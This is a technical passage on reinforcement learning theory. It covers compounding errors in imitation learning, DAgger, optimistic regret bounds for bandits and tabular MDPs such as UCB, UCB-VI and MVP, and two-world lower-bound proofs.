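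Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that these compounding errors lead to a regret bound that grows with the square of the horizon. The performance difference lemma gives a short derivation. Let the expert be deterministic, and let ε be the probability that the copy chooses a different action, averaged over the states the expert visits. Average the copy's advantages over those states. Where the copy agrees with the expert, the expert's action has no advantage over it. Where they differ, the advantage is at most H. The total over H steps is therefore at most

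J_R(expert) − J_R(copy) ≤ H²ε

*Offline Reinforcement Learning with Realizability and Single-policy Concentrability* (2022) takes the same step in the discounted setting.

In the example, H²ε is 10, about twice the actual loss, because the errors are spread evenly over the episode. If the copy made all its errors at the first step, an average rate of 0.001 would give it a 0.1 probability of erring there and losing all 100, so its expected loss would be exactly 10. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) confirm in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* that the bound cannot be improved without further assumptions. They also cite an example from sequence prediction, in which a program learns to predict each item from the correct previous item but later must use its own previous prediction. By their formula, an error rate of 0.001 in training leads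 to about 4.7 expected mistakes in a sequence of 100, instead of 0.1.

### Correcting the learner in its own states

Ross and colleagues get a better bound by reversing the roles in the lemma. They average the expert's advantages over the states the copy visits. Let ε′ be the copy's error rate in those states, and let u be the most that a single wrong action can cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. Then

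J_R(expert) − J_R(copy) ≤ uHε′

If an error adds loss only at the step where it occurs, u is 1. If the expert could recover from any mistake with a total added loss of 3, u is 3. If mistakes are irreversible, u can be as large as H, and the bound is no better than before.

Behaviour cloning doesn't control ε′, however. A driver who never leaves the road gives no demonstrations of how to get back onto it. A car trained on that driver's records may stay on the verge after leaving the road, even though the driver could have recovered in three steps. Its expected loss is then 4.9 in the running example. If its error rate were 0.001 in all the states it visits, including those on the verge, the loss would be at most 3 × 100 × 0.001 = 0.3. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) also notes that low imitation error does not guarantee success in use, which depends on whether the demonstrations cover the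 states the robot will meet.

DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), the algorithm that Ross and colleagues propose, collects the missing demonstrations:

1. The expert acts, and the learner trains a first policy on the recorded states and actions.
2. The learner runs its current policy and records the states it visits.
3. The expert labels each of these states with the action it would have taken there.
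4. The learner adds the labels to all earlier data, trains a new policy on the whole set and returns to step 2.

In early rounds the expert may share control, because a poor first policy can reach states that no later policy will visit. At the end, the learner keeps the policy that does best on validation data.

The proof that this works uses regret in the hindsight sense. Each round counts as one decision, and a policy's loss in round i is its prediction error in the states that the round-i policy visited. Training on all the data so far means choosing the policy that would have done best in the past rounds. For bounded, strongly convex losses, the average regret of this method tends to zero. The policies' average error in their own states therefore approaches ε_N, the average error of the best single policy on the states from all N rounds. At least one of the policies does no worse than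 the average. If the loss function is at least as large as the chance of a wrong action, that policy loses at most uHε_N plus a constant. This bound requires about uH rounds, up to logarithmic factors, with unlimited episodes in each.

DAgger outperformed earlier methods in experiments with a kart-racing game, where the expert was a human, and Super Mario Bros., where the expert was a planning program.

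Besides recordings, DAgger needs an expert who is available throughout training and can say what to do in situations the expert would never have reached. The unfinished policy also has to act during training, which is harmless in a kart game but can be dangerous on a public road. The bound is useful only if u is small and some policy in the learner's class predicts the expert well across all the states collected. If no policy does, ε_N stays large however long training lasts.

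### Whether the loss must grow with H²

How fast the loss grows with the horizon H depends on which quantity is fixed. The bound H²ε assumes a given error rate ε, while later work studies the loss after a given number of demonstrations.

*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) proves a lower bound of order SH²/N on the learner's loss after N expert episodes. The bound arises because, at each of H steps, the learner can have a chance of about S/N of meeting a state missing from the data, and a wrong action there can lose up to H in reward. The bound holds even if the learner may query the expert in the states it visits during N episodes, so DAgger's advantage disappears in the worst case. When the transition probabilities are known and the expert is deterministic, an algorithm in the paper loses only order SH^(3/2)/N, which at H = 100 is a tenth as much, ignoring constants.

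Other results seem to contradict the quadratic rate. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) credits Foster and colleagues with showing, in 2024, that a change of loss function alone may remove the harmful dependence on the horizon in discrete problems. A simple case shows how this is possible. Suppose the learner has M deterministic candidate policies, one of which is the expert's, and discards any that disagrees with a recorded action. A candidate that would depart from the expert somewhere in a fraction p of episodes survives n recordings with probability (1 − p)^n, which is at most e^(−pn). With probability at least 1 − δ, then, every survivor has p ≤ log(M/δ)/n and loses at most

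H · log(M/δ)/n

With a million candidates, 1,000 recordings and δ = 0.01, that is 1.8 out of 100. The horizon appears only once because the calculation treats a whole episode as one observation instead of adding up separate error rates for each step. If rewards are scaled so that an episode's total is at most 1, the horizon doesn't appear at all.

This is compatible with the lower bound. A learner that allows a separate rule for every state at every step has M = A^(SH) candidates, so log M = SH log A, which brings back the second factor of H. The quadratic rate applies to learners that must learn each step separately, while a policy that uses the same parameters throughout the episode can avoid it.

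The argument also holds only if the expert's policy is among the candidates. *To Distill or Decide?* (2025) tested imitation in problems where the learner sees only part of the state. The loss of behaviour cloning, divided by the horizon and the prediction error, still rose strongly with the horizon. DAgger's rose less, probably because the learner could recover from mistakes. Earlier experiments with learners that could represent the expert had found little dependence on the horizon, so the paper suggests that errors compound mainly because the learner can't represent the expert, rather than because of a shortage of data. If so, recording more demonstrations of the same kind won't stop the compounding.

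*Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (2026) proves that when an expert's actions are sometimes corrupted, any method using only recordings of them has a worst-case error that grows exponentially with the horizon, far faster than quadratic growth. If each action independently has a 5 percent chance of being corrupted, only 0.6 percent of 100-step episodes are free of corruption, so the recordings contain little information about where uncorrupted behaviour leads. The paper favours training on the learner's own episodes with expert feedback, as DAgger does.

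Errors can also grow exponentially with a perfect expert if actions are continuous, such as steering angles. The learned policy then never matches the expert exactly, and an unstable system amplifies the difference. A deviation of 0.001 that grows by 10 percent per step reaches almost 14 after 100 steps. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection* cites a 2025 proof by Simchowitz and colleagues that changing the learning procedure cannot prevent this in general. It therefore studies having the policy commit to several actions at a time and collecting demonstrations from a wider range of situations instead.

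Many systems round continuous actions to a finite set of values. *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* (2026) proves that a broad class of offline methods cannot in general achieve a loss below order H times the sum of the statistical error and the rounding error. For stochastic experts, the statistical part is of order H/√n after n demonstrations. More data reduces that part, but reducing the loss from rounding requires a finer set of actions.

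## Upper bounds: how an algorithm keeps regret low

An agent that always picks the action with the best record so far can settle permanently on a bad one. If the best arm of a bandit returns a low reward on its first pull, the agent may never pull it again, and its regret then grows at a constant rate. Most algorithms with proven regret bounds avoid this through optimism. They score each action by the highest value still plausible given the data, and choose the action with the highest score. If that action is as good as its score, the agent incurs no regret by taking it; otherwise, the agent collects data that lowers the score.

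### The upper confidence bound rule

The upper confidence bound (UCB) algorithm applies optimism to bandits. In the version that Chen and colleagues analyse, mean rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the noise is Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1. The agent first pulls every arm once. In each later round, it pulls the arm with the largest index

r̄(a) + √(2L / N(a)), where L = log(T²/δ)

Here r̄(a) is the arm's average reward so far, N(a) is the number of times the agent has pulled it, and δ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how cautious the agent is. The second term is the exploration bonus. With T = 1,000 and δ = 0.1, L is about 16.1. An arm that has averaged 0.7 over 100 pulls has an index of 0.70 + 0.57 = 1.27, and an arm that has averaged 0.4 over 10 pulls has an index of 0.40 + 1.80 = 2.20. The agent pulls the second arm because its true mean is still very uncertain after ten pulls.

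To bound the regret, we first check that the bonus covers the estimation error. The average of n pulls falls short of the true mean by more than √(2L/n) with probability at most e^(−L) = δ/T², and the same bound holds for overshooting by that much. The agent decides whether to pull an arm again after seeing its earlier rewards, so the number of pulls is random and we need the guarantee for every n from 1 to T. For each n, the best arm's average must not fall short by more than √(2L/n), and no other arm's average may overshoot by more than that. These are AT conditions in total, so the chance that any of them fails is at most AT · δ/T² = Aδ/T.

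Suppose they all hold, and the agent pulls an inferior arm a that it has already pulled n times. The index of a must be at least as large as the index of the best arm, which is at least r*. But the index of a is at most r(a) + 2√(2L/n), because its average overshoots by at most one bonus and the algorithm adds another. So

Δ(a) ≤ 2√(2L/n), which means n ≤ 8L/Δ(a)²

The agent therefore pulls arm a at most 8L/Δ(a)² + 1 times, and each pull costs Δ(a). If one of the conditions fails, the regret is still at most T, which adds at most Aδ to the expectation. Summing over the inferior arms gives

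E[Regret(T)] ≤ Σ_{a: Δ(a)>0} (8L/Δ(a) + Δ(a)) + Aδ

Chen and colleagues state this bound in the simpler form 10L · Σ 1/Δ(a). It grows only logarithmically with T, but it becomes useless when a gap is tiny. An arm with a gap of 0.0001 contributes 100,000L to the bound, although pulling it a million times would add only 100 to the regret.

The second bound treats small gaps separately. Choose a threshold g. The arms with gaps below g cost at most gT between them, however often the agent pulls them. Each of the others costs at most about 8L/g. The total, gT + 8AL/g, is smallest when g = √(8AL/T), where it equals about 5.7√(ATL). After adding the small terms and rounding up, we get the worst-case bound of Chen and colleagues:

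E[Regret(T)] ≤ 8√(AT log(T²/δ))

This bound holds for any gaps, provided that T ≥ A ≥ 2. No algorithm can improve on its √(AT) growth by more than a logarithmic factor.

A bound like this can be correct but uninformative when T is small. With two arms, T = 1,000 and δ = 0.1, it limits the regret to about 1,436, but even an agent that pulled the wrong arm every time would have a regret of at most 1,000. The bound only drops below T after about 2,300 rounds. At a million rounds it is about 62,000, or 6 percent of the largest possible regret.

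In the earlier example with three arms and gaps of 0.1 and 0.5, the worst-case bound is about 75,800 at a million rounds, and the gap-based bound is about 3,590. At 1,000 rounds both bounds exceed 1,000, but the agent in that example lost 23, and another agent could easily do as well.

### UCRL2: optimism about transitions

Exploration is harder in an MDP because the agent may need a long sequence of good choices to reach a state worth knowing about. Azar, Osband and Munos (2017), in *Minimax Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*, point out that algorithms that explore by occasionally taking a random action may take exponentially long to learn. If the only reward lies at the end of a corridor, and the agent must choose correctly between two actions at each of 20 steps, an agent choosing at random reaches it about once in a million episodes. An optimistic agent assigns high values to states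 it doesn't know, so it plans a route toward them.

UCRL2 is optimistic about the transition probabilities. It keeps a confidence set of all MDPs whose transition probabilities are reasonably consistent with the recorded transitions. It then searches this set for the MDP whose optimal policy has the highest value, and follows that policy.

Azar and colleagues give UCRL2's regret as Õ(HS√(AT)), where T counts steps, and trace one excess factor of √S to the confidence set. After n visits to a state and action, the errors in the estimated probabilities of S next states can add up to about √(S/n). UCRL2 allows for the case where the estimates are too low for high-value states and too high for the others, which would change the expected value of the next state by about H√(S/n). For a value function chosen before seeing the data, overestimates and underestimates largely cancel, and the error is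 only about H/√n. With 100 possible next states, UCRL2's allowance is therefore about ten times too large.

### UCB-VI: bonuses on values

UCB-VI, short for upper confidence bound value iteration, avoids the excess by attaching bonuses to values directly. Azar and colleagues assume that the agent knows the reward function. Before each episode, the agent updates its policy, and then it acts:

1. For each state, action and step, the agent estimates the probability of each next state by the fraction of past visits that led there.
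2. Starting from the last step and working backwards, it computes optimistic action values, capped at H: Q̄_h(s, a) = min{R_h(s, a) + Σ_{s′} P̂_h(s′ | s, a) · V̄_{h+1}(s′) + b_h(s, a), H}.
3. It sets V̄_h(s) to the largest Q̄_h(s, a) over the actions. Any action it has never tried in a state gets the maximum value, H.
4. It follows the policy that takes the action with the largest Q̄ in each state for the whole episode, then adds the observed transitions to its records.

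This is the ordinary backward recursion for a known MDP with a bonus b_h added at each step, and it takes about as much computation. After n visits, the simplest bonus is of order H/√n times a logarithm, since the value of the next state lies between 0 and H.

If the bonus covers the estimation error at every step, then V̄ is at least V* everywhere, so the loss in an episode, V* − V^π, is at most V̄ − V^π. Both V̄ and V^π refer to the policy π that the agent follows, so we can expand their difference step by step along the agent's path, as in the simulation lemma. Each step contributes the bonus, an estimation error of at most about the same size, and corrections that matter less as data accumulate. The regret is therefore roughly the sum of all the bonuses on the agent's path.

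That sum cannot grow quickly. The bonuses for a given state, action and step shrink like H/√1, H/√2, H/√3 and so on, so N visits contribute at most 2H√N. There are SAH such combinations and KH visits in total, and the sum is largest when the visits are spread evenly. That makes it at most

2H · √(SAH · KH) = 2H²√(SAK)

### How variance-based bonuses save a factor of √H

The simple bonus allows for an error on the scale of H at every step, as if the agent's whole future could depend on each transition. This is too pessimistic, because the outcome of an episode can be very uncertain at a few steps or slightly uncertain at many, but it can't be very uncertain at every step.

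The variance-based bonus takes advantage of this. Leaving out logarithms and constants, it is

b_h(s, a) ≈ √(Var(V̄_{h+1}) / n) + H/n

where Var is the variance of the next state's estimated value under the estimated transition probabilities. If every likely next state has about the same value, the bonus is small even after few visits.

To bound the sum of the variances over an episode, let X_h = R_h(s_h, a_h) + V_{h+1}^π(s_{h+1}) − V_h^π(s_h), which is the change in the agent's expected total reward at step h. Its average is zero whatever happened before, so the variance of the sum of all X_h equals the sum of their variances. When we add the X_h, the intermediate values cancel, as they did in the proof of the performance difference lemma, leaving the total reward minus its expected value. The step-by-step variances therefore add up, on average, to the variance of the episode's total reward,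 which is at most H² because the total lies between 0 and H. Bounding each of the H variances separately by H² would allow H³.

In the earlier example of the machine that may break down during 100 steps, the total reward has a variance of only about 300, whereas H² is 10,000 and H³ is a million.

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the sum of the terms √(Var/n) over all visits is at most √(Σ 1/n) · √(Σ Var). The first sum is at most about SAH · log K, because each state, action and step contributes 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 and so on. The second is at most about KH². Apart from logarithms, the regret is then of order

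√(SAH) · √(KH²) = √(SAH³K)

which is smaller than H²√(SAK) by a factor of √H. If the transition probabilities are the same at every step, the agent can pool its visits from different steps. There are then only SA combinations to learn about instead of SAH, and the rate becomes H√(SAK). Azar and colleagues study this case.

The theorem also contains terms that do not shrink so conveniently. With L = log(5HSAT/δ), Azar and colleagues prove that with probability at least 1 − δ,

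Regret(K) ≤ 30HL√(SAK) + 2500H²S²AL² + 4H^(3/2)√(KL)

The middle term arises because the agent estimates transitions and values from the same data, so the errors in the two may be correlated. Azar and colleagues handle this by analysing the error for the fixed function V* and separately bounding the remaining difference between V̄ and V*, which is large early in learning. For 20 states, 4 actions, 10 steps and δ = 0.1, the full bound falls below the largest possible regret only after about 60 billion episodes.

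Even ignoring constants and logarithms, the leading term in UCB-VI's regret bound dominates only after about H²S³A episodes, or 3.2 million in this example. When transitions can change from step to step within an episode, the corresponding figure in Chen and colleagues' analysis is H³S³A, or 32 million.

### MVP: the optimal rate from the start

A variant of UCB-VI called Monotonic Value Propagation (MVP) removes this long initial phase. Zhang and colleagues proposed it in 2021 and, as Chen and colleagues recount, later proved that its regret is

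Õ(min{√(SAH³K), HK})

for any number of episodes, when transitions may change with the step. The second part of the minimum is the trivial bound, since no episode can cost more than H. No algorithm can have a better worst-case rate, apart from logarithmic factors.

MVP uses the same variance-based bonuses as UCB-VI but updates its estimates less often, only when the number of visits to some combination of state, action and step reaches a power of two. It then re-estimates that combination's transition probabilities from the latest batch of visits, recomputes all the values and keeps the resulting policy until the next update.

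This makes the data easier to analyse. The estimate P̂_h depends on transitions at step h, while V̄_{h+1} depends on transitions at later steps. If the visit counts were fixed in advance, the two would be independent and standard inequalities would apply. The counts aren't fixed, but a proof can consider every possible history of counts and show that the inequalities hold for all of them at once. UCB-VI recomputes its policy after every episode, so the number of histories grows exponentially with K and this argument gives a poor bound. The doubling rule limits the number of relevant histories to

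(4SAHK)^(SAH log₂K + 1)

The regret bound depends only on the logarithm of this number, and that logarithm grows like SAH times the square of log K. The proof no longer has to replace V̄ with V*, so the term that delayed UCB-VI disappears.

Updating less often also helps in practice, because deploying a new policy may be expensive. With 20 states, 4 actions and 10 steps per episode, MVP changes its policy at most 16,000 times in a million episodes, while UCB-VI may change it every episode.

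The claim that MVP has no long initial phase covers only powers of S, A and H, not constants. Chen and colleagues' proof multiplies several terms by a logarithmic factor that includes the number 40,000 and the cube of log₂K. It relies on the trivial bound until K exceeds SAH times that factor, which takes about 3 × 10^15 episodes in the same example. Chen and colleagues chose the numbers in that factor for convenience, so the algorithm may do much better. It is also unclear whether UCB-VI needs its long initial phase, since nobody has proved a lower bound for that algorithm.

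### Posterior sampling and optimistic Q-learning

Posterior sampling explores without bonuses. The agent starts with a prior distribution over MDPs and updates it as data come in. Before each episode it draws one MDP from the updated distribution, finds the best policy for it and follows that policy throughout the episode. The idea goes back to Thompson's 1933 work on choosing between treatments. In a bandit, an arm that has a 10 percent chance of being the best, given the data so far, is pulled with 10 percent probability. The agent therefore keeps trying uncertain arms but rarely pulls those that are almost certainly inferior.

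Azar and colleagues note that guarantees for the basic method covered only Bayesian regret, so they didn't rule out high regret in a problem that is unlikely under the prior. In 2017 Agrawal and Jia analysed a more optimistic variant, which draws several samples and uses the most favourable, and proved a worst-case bound for it.

Optimistic Q-learning, which Jin and colleagues analysed in 2018, does not estimate transition probabilities at all. It stores one value for each state, action and step and changes that value after every visit. On the nth visit, the update is

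Q̄_h(s, a) ← (1 − η_n) · Q̄_h(s, a) + η_n · [R_h(s, a) + V̄_{h+1}(s′) + b_n]

where s′ is the state the agent reached, b_n is a bonus of order √(H³/n) and the learning rate is η_n = (H + 1)/(H + n). An ordinary average would use 1/n. With H = 10 and n = 100, the learning rate is 0.1 instead of 0.01, so recent visits count for much more. This is important because early visits used poor estimates of later values. The rate also limits how far errors spread. The total influence of an error on all future updates at the previous step is at most 1 + 1/H times its size, and over H steps this multiplies it by at most (1 + 1/H)^H, which is below 2.72.

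The method's advantage is that it needs less memory. With 20 states, 4 actions and 10 steps, it stores 800 action values, while a model-based algorithm stores 16,000 transition probabilities. The method's regret is Õ(√(SAH⁵K)), or Õ(√(SAH⁴K)) for large K with variance-based bonuses. More elaborate versions reach √(SAH³K), but Chen and colleagues report that even the best of them has an initial phase that grows with a high power of H.

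### Comparing the rates

The formulas in different papers are easy to misread because T is the number of episodes in some and the number of steps in others, and because only some papers allow the transition probabilities to change with the step. When the probabilities can change, there are H times as many to learn, which multiplies the best rate by √H. Azar and colleagues' bound of √(HSAT) and Chen and colleagues' bound of √(SAH³K) are each optimal for their own setting.

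The following table assumes that the reward at each step is between 0 and 1. K is the number of episodes, and T = KH is the total number of steps. The rates omit constants, logarithmic factors and lower-order terms. The last column gives their values for S = 20, A = 4, H = 10 and K = 1 million, where the largest possible regret is 10 million.

| Algorithm | Transitions may change with the step | Rate in K | Rate in T | Example |
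|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCRL2 | No | S√(AH³K) | HS√(AT) | 1,265,000 |
| UCB-VI, simple bonus | No | √(SAH³K) | H√(SAT) | 283,000 |
| UCB-VI, variance-based bonus | No | H√(SAK) | √(HSAT) | 89,000 |
| UCB-VI, variance-based bonus | Yes | √(SAH³K) | H√(SAT) | 283,000 |
| MVP | Yes | √(SAH³K) | H√(SAT) | 283,000 |
| Optimistic Q-learning, simple bonus | Yes | √(SAH⁵K) | H²√(SAT) | 2,828,000 |
| Optimistic Q-learning, variance-based bonus | Yes | √(SAH⁴K) | √(H³SAT) | 894,000 |

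With one state and one step, the bound in every row reduces to √(AT), the rate of UCB for bandits. UCB-VI with variance-based bonuses is still in its initial phase after a million episodes, so its two figures in the last column leave out terms that are larger at that point than the ones included.

A rate translates into a number of episodes once we choose a tolerance. If the regret is √(SAH³K), the average loss per episode is √(SAH³/K), and it drops to ε when

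K = SAH³/ε²

In the example, a tolerance of 0.5 is 5 percent of the maximum total reward of 10. Reaching it takes 20 × 4 × 1,000 / 0.25 = 320,000 episodes, or 3.2 million steps, again ignoring constants and logarithms. Halving the tolerance raises this to 1.28 million episodes. If transitions are the same at every step, the rate of Azar and colleagues gives 32,000 episodes for a tolerance of 0.5, while optimistic Q-learning with the simple bonus needs 32 million.

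In the worst case, an agent with a simulator would need about as many transitions as MVP. Chen and colleagues find this somewhat surprising, since MVP has to reach a state before it can learn anything about that state.

### Lower regret in easier problems

The rates in the table apply to the hardest problem of each size. As in bandits, regret can grow much more slowly when the inferior actions are clearly worse than the best one. In an MDP, the gap of action a in state s at step h is V*_h(s) − Q*_h(s, a), the negative of its advantage under the optimal policy.

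Simchowitz and Jamieson (2019), in *Non-Asymptotic Gap-Dependent Regret Bounds for Tabular MDPs*, prove a logarithmic bound for an optimistic algorithm called StrongEuler. Its expected regret is at most of the order of log T times the sum of three terms (the last has a further logarithmic factor):

Σ H³/gap(s, a) + H³ · M/gap_min + H⁴SA · max(S, H)

The sum in the first term covers state–action pairs that are never optimal, and gap(s, a) is the pair's smallest gap over the steps. In the second term, M is the number of pairs that are optimal at some step, and gap_min is the smallest nonzero gap in the problem. The third term hardly depends on the gaps and reflects the early period when all estimates are poor.

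The second term has no counterpart in the bandit bound, and it can be much larger than the first. Suppose there are 20 states with 4 actions each, and exactly one action is optimal in each state. Of the 60 inferior pairs, 59 have a gap of 0.5 and one has a gap of 0.001. Leaving out the common factor H³, the first term is 118 + 1,000 = 1,118, but the second is 20/0.001 = 20,000, so a single close decision dominates the bound. Simchowitz and Jamieson prove that StrongEuler and other recent optimistic algorithms cannot avoid a term of this kind, so a sharper analysis would not remove it. StrongEuler also has the worst-case rate √(HSAT), which gives a better bound when the gaps or T are small.

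Regret can also be low because an environment is predictable. If an action taken in a given state always leads to the same next state, the agent learns that transition by trying it once. Researchers had already proved bounds for episodic problems based on the variance of the transitions. Zamir, Zurek and Chen (2026) prove the first optimal bounds of this kind for agents that never start a new episode, in *Optimal Variance-Dependent Regret Bounds for Infinite-Horizon MDPs*.

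When the benchmark is the best long-run average reward, the difficulty of a problem depends on its span, the largest difference in total reward from starting in one state rather than another. The span is never larger than the diameter D, the expected time to travel between the two states farthest apart. UCRL2 has a regret of Õ(DS√(AT)), while the best possible worst-case rate is √(span · SAT).

Zamir and colleagues propose an algorithm called FOCUS, with a regret of

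Õ(√(SA · Var) + lower-order terms)

where Var adds up the variance of the next state's optimal value along the agent's path. Var is at most of order span · T for large T, so FOCUS has the best worst-case rate. In a deterministic environment Var is zero, and the regret hardly grows with T at all.

FOCUS treats the problem as discounted, with a discount factor of 1 − 1/T. It adds variance-based bonuses and limits how much the estimated values of different states can differ. At each update, it repeats the value calculation until the values converge. In their proof, Zamir and colleagues first bound the regret measured from the states the agent reaches. This measure can miss earlier mistakes, as in the two-room example, but when the agent can always return to the better states, they can convert the result into a bound on ordinary regret.

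FOCUS also has a much shorter initial phase. The only earlier algorithm that was both practical to compute and optimal in the worst case needed about span^10 · S^40 · A^20 steps to reach the optimal rate, or about 10^71 steps with 20 states, 4 actions and a span of 5. FOCUS needs about span · S³A steps, or 160,000 in the same example, if the agent knows the span in advance. If it doesn't, the lower-order term in the regret grows with the square of the span instead of in proportion to it, and no algorithm can avoid this.

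### What the bounds assume

All of these guarantees rest on conditions that are easy to overlook in the formulas:

- The agent observes the state exactly, and the Markov property holds.
- States and actions are few enough for the agent to try each combination many times. The bounds are useless for a problem with more states than the agent could ever visit.
- Transitions and rewards follow the same rules from one episode to the next.
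- A mistake has limited consequences. In episodic problems, the agent starts afresh after at most H steps. Average-reward bounds for continuing problems require that it can get back to the states that matter.
- The agent may try any action. UCB pulls every arm at least once, including one that would harm a patient.
- The agent knows the range of the rewards and, in episodic problems, the length of an episode.

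The reward must also be the right one. Theorems that assume a known reward extend easily to an agent that observes noisy rewards, if the observations are correct on average. The agent can then add a bonus for its remaining uncertainty about the reward, which shrinks with every visit.

A systematic error in the reward signal doesn't shrink with more episodes. If the signal is off by up to ε at each step, a comparison between two policies may be off by as much as 2εH. With ten steps and an error of 0.05, an agent with zero regret under the observed reward can still lose 1 per episode under the true reward, which is twice the tolerance of 0.5 in the earlier calculation.

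## Lower bounds: why no algorithm can do better

MVP's worst-case regret grows like √(SAH³K), and no algorithm can have a better rate, apart from logarithmic factors. This claim covers even algorithms that nobody has invented yet, so testing algorithms one at a time can't establish it. The proof uses two problems in which an agent sees nearly the same data but should act differently, so any agent must do badly in at least one of them. The simplest example of this two-world argument is a bandit with two arms.

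### Two worlds that look alike

The rewards of both arms have Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1. The agent plays T rounds, and d is a small positive number that we choose later.

| | Mean of arm 1 | Mean of arm 2 | Better arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| World 1 | d | 0 | Arm 1 |
| World 2 | d | 2d | Arm 2 |

A wrong pull costs d in both worlds. Let N be the number of times the agent pulls arm 2. If N is at least T/2, the agent loses at least dT/2 in world 1. If N is smaller, it loses at least dT/2 in world 2. Writing P₁ and P₂ for probabilities in the two worlds, we get

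Regret₁ ≥ (dT/2) · P₁(N ≥ T/2)

Regret₂ ≥ (dT/2) · P₂(N < T/2)

To have low regret in both worlds, the agent must usually avoid arm 2 in world 1 and usually pull it in world 2. It can do this only if it can use its data to tell the worlds apart.

The KL divergence measures how different the data are. In either world, the probability of a particular history of pulls and rewards is a product with two factors per round: the chance that the agent picks that arm, given what it has seen so far, and the probability density of the reward from that arm. Now divide the probability of a history in world 1 by its probability in world 2. The agent's choice probabilities cancel, because it runs the same algorithm in both worlds. The densities for arm 1 cancel too. That leaves one ratio for each pull of arm 2, and the logarithm of this ratio has an average of (2d)²/2 = 2d² in world 1. Adding up the pulls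 gives

KL(P₁ ‖ P₂) = 2d² · E₁[N] ≤ 2d²T

*Multi-arm bandits* (Chi, 2023) gives the general version, in which each arm contributes its expected number of pulls times the KL divergence between its two reward distributions.

### The Bretagnolle–Huber inequality

We still need to turn a small KL divergence into a high chance of error. Rogers (2018), in *Information Theoretic Minimax Lower Bounds*, describes the underlying statistical problem, which is to decide from a set of observations which of two distributions produced them. The Bretagnolle–Huber inequality limits how well anyone can do this. For any event E and its complement Eᶜ,

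P₁(E) + P₂(Eᶜ) ≥ ½ · exp(−KL(P₁ ‖ P₂))

If we decide for world 2 whenever E happens, the left-hand side is the sum of the two error probabilities.

The proof is short. Write p₁ and p₂ for the probabilities of a single outcome in the two worlds. Each outcome lies either in E or in Eᶜ, so it adds either p₁ or p₂ to the left-hand side, which is therefore at least Σ min(p₁, p₂). The smaller of the two times the larger is p₁p₂, and the larger ones add up to at most 2, so the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

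Σ min(p₁, p₂) ≥ ½ · (Σ √(p₁p₂))²

The sum on the right is the average of √(p₂/p₁) in world 1. By Jensen's inequality this average is at least exp(−KL/2), and squaring it gives the result. (For continuous rewards, integrals replace the sums.)

Taking N ≥ T/2 as the event E, we can add the two regrets:

Regret₁ + Regret₂ ≥ (dT/4) · exp(−2d²T)

A larger d increases the regret from each mistake but also makes mistakes easier to avoid. The right-hand side is largest at d = 1/(2√T), where it equals e^(−1/2)√T/8, or about 0.076√T. In at least one of the worlds, the agent's regret is at least half of this, or about 0.038√T.

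With 10,000 rounds, d is 0.005. Even if the agent pulled arm 2 in every round, its average reward would typically be off by 0.01, which is as much as the two worlds differ. The theorem guarantees a regret of at least 3.8 in one of them. An agent that chose between the arms by flipping a coin would have a regret of 25 in both.

The constant 0.038 is not the best possible. At a KL divergence of ½, the Bretagnolle–Huber inequality guarantees a total error of at least 0.30, while the best test for distinguishing two Gaussians at that divergence has a total error of 0.62. Pinsker's inequality guarantees at least 0.5, which would raise the constant to 0.0625. *Instance-dependent sequential limits as an exact information ledger* (2026) compares these inequalities and notes that Vajda's tight lower bound is the sharpest of this type. But Pinsker's lower bound on the error falls to zero once the KL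 divergence reaches 2, and the proof of the logarithmic bound below needs much larger divergences.

### Why the proof covers every algorithm

The agent's choice probabilities cancelled regardless of their values, so the argument applies to any agent, including one that plans all its pulls in advance, reacts to every reward, randomises, or has unlimited computing power. It applies even if the agent knows T and d and knows that it is in one of these two worlds. Committing to one world doesn't help either, because an agent that always pulls arm 1 has no regret in world 1 but has regret dT = √T/2 in world 2.

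Outside information about the rewards would help. The best mean is d in one world and 2d in the other, so an agent that knew the best mean would also know which world it was in. Bubeck, Perchet and Rigollet (2013), in *Bounded regret in stochastic multi-armed bandits*, prove that an agent can keep its regret below a fixed limit forever if it knows the best mean and a positive lower bound on the smallest gap. They also prove that knowing the gap alone is not enough. The gap is d in both worlds, so knowing it would not tell the agent which one it was in.

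The argument extends to A arms. Suppose one arm has a mean of d and the others have a mean of 0. The other A − 1 arms share at most T pulls, so at least one gets no more than T/(A − 1) on average. In world 2, we raise that arm's mean to 2d. The choice of arm can depend on the algorithm because we only need to show that every algorithm does badly on some problem. The KL divergence is now at most 2d²T/(A − 1), so we can choose a larger d, and the same calculation gives a regret of at least about 0.038√((A − 1)T) for T ≥ A − 1. For arms whose rewards are either 0 or 1, Osband and Van Roy give a bound of √(AT)/24.

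### Hiding a bandit inside an MDP

To get a lower bound for MDPs, we can build one in which the agent faces a bandit with very many arms. Jin and colleagues stated the rate √(SAH³K) in 2018 but only sketched a proof. Darwiche Domingues, Ménard and colleagues (2020), in *Episodic Reinforcement Learning in Finite MDPs*, supplied a full one. An episode in their MDP goes as follows:

1. The agent starts in a waiting state. At each step it may stay or leave, but it must leave within the first third of the episode.
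2. After leaving, it moves down a tree in which each action leads to a different branch. The tree contains all but three of the states.
3. At the bottom of the tree, it takes one more action, which leads to a good state or a bad state with equal probability. For one combination of step, final branch and action, the chance of reaching the good state is higher by a small amount ε.
4. The agent stays in the good or bad state until the episode ends. The good state pays 1 per step, starting at a fixed step so that leaving the waiting state early brings no advantage. The bad state pays nothing.

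In a problem with 24 states, 4 actions and 12 steps, the agent can leave at any of 4 steps, reach any of 16 ends of the tree and choose any of 4 actions there, which makes 256 combinations. Each episode tests one combination and gives a reward of either 0 or 5. Over a million episodes, the agent can try each combination about 3,900 times on average, and the observed success rate after that many tries is typically off by 0.008. The proof sets ε, the better combination's advantage in success rate, to about 0.0056. This is smaller than the typical error, so the agent can't reliably find the better combination. An agent that learned nothing would lose about 28,000 in total reward, and the proof shows that every agent loses at least half of that on at least one of the 256 versions of the problem.

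In general there are about HSA combinations, and choosing well matters on the scale of H. A bandit with HSA arms has a regret of order √(HSAK), and multiplying by H gives √(SAH³K). For K ≥ HSA, and with some conditions on the shape of the tree, the theorem has an explicit constant:

Regret(K) ≥ √(SAH³K) / (48√6)

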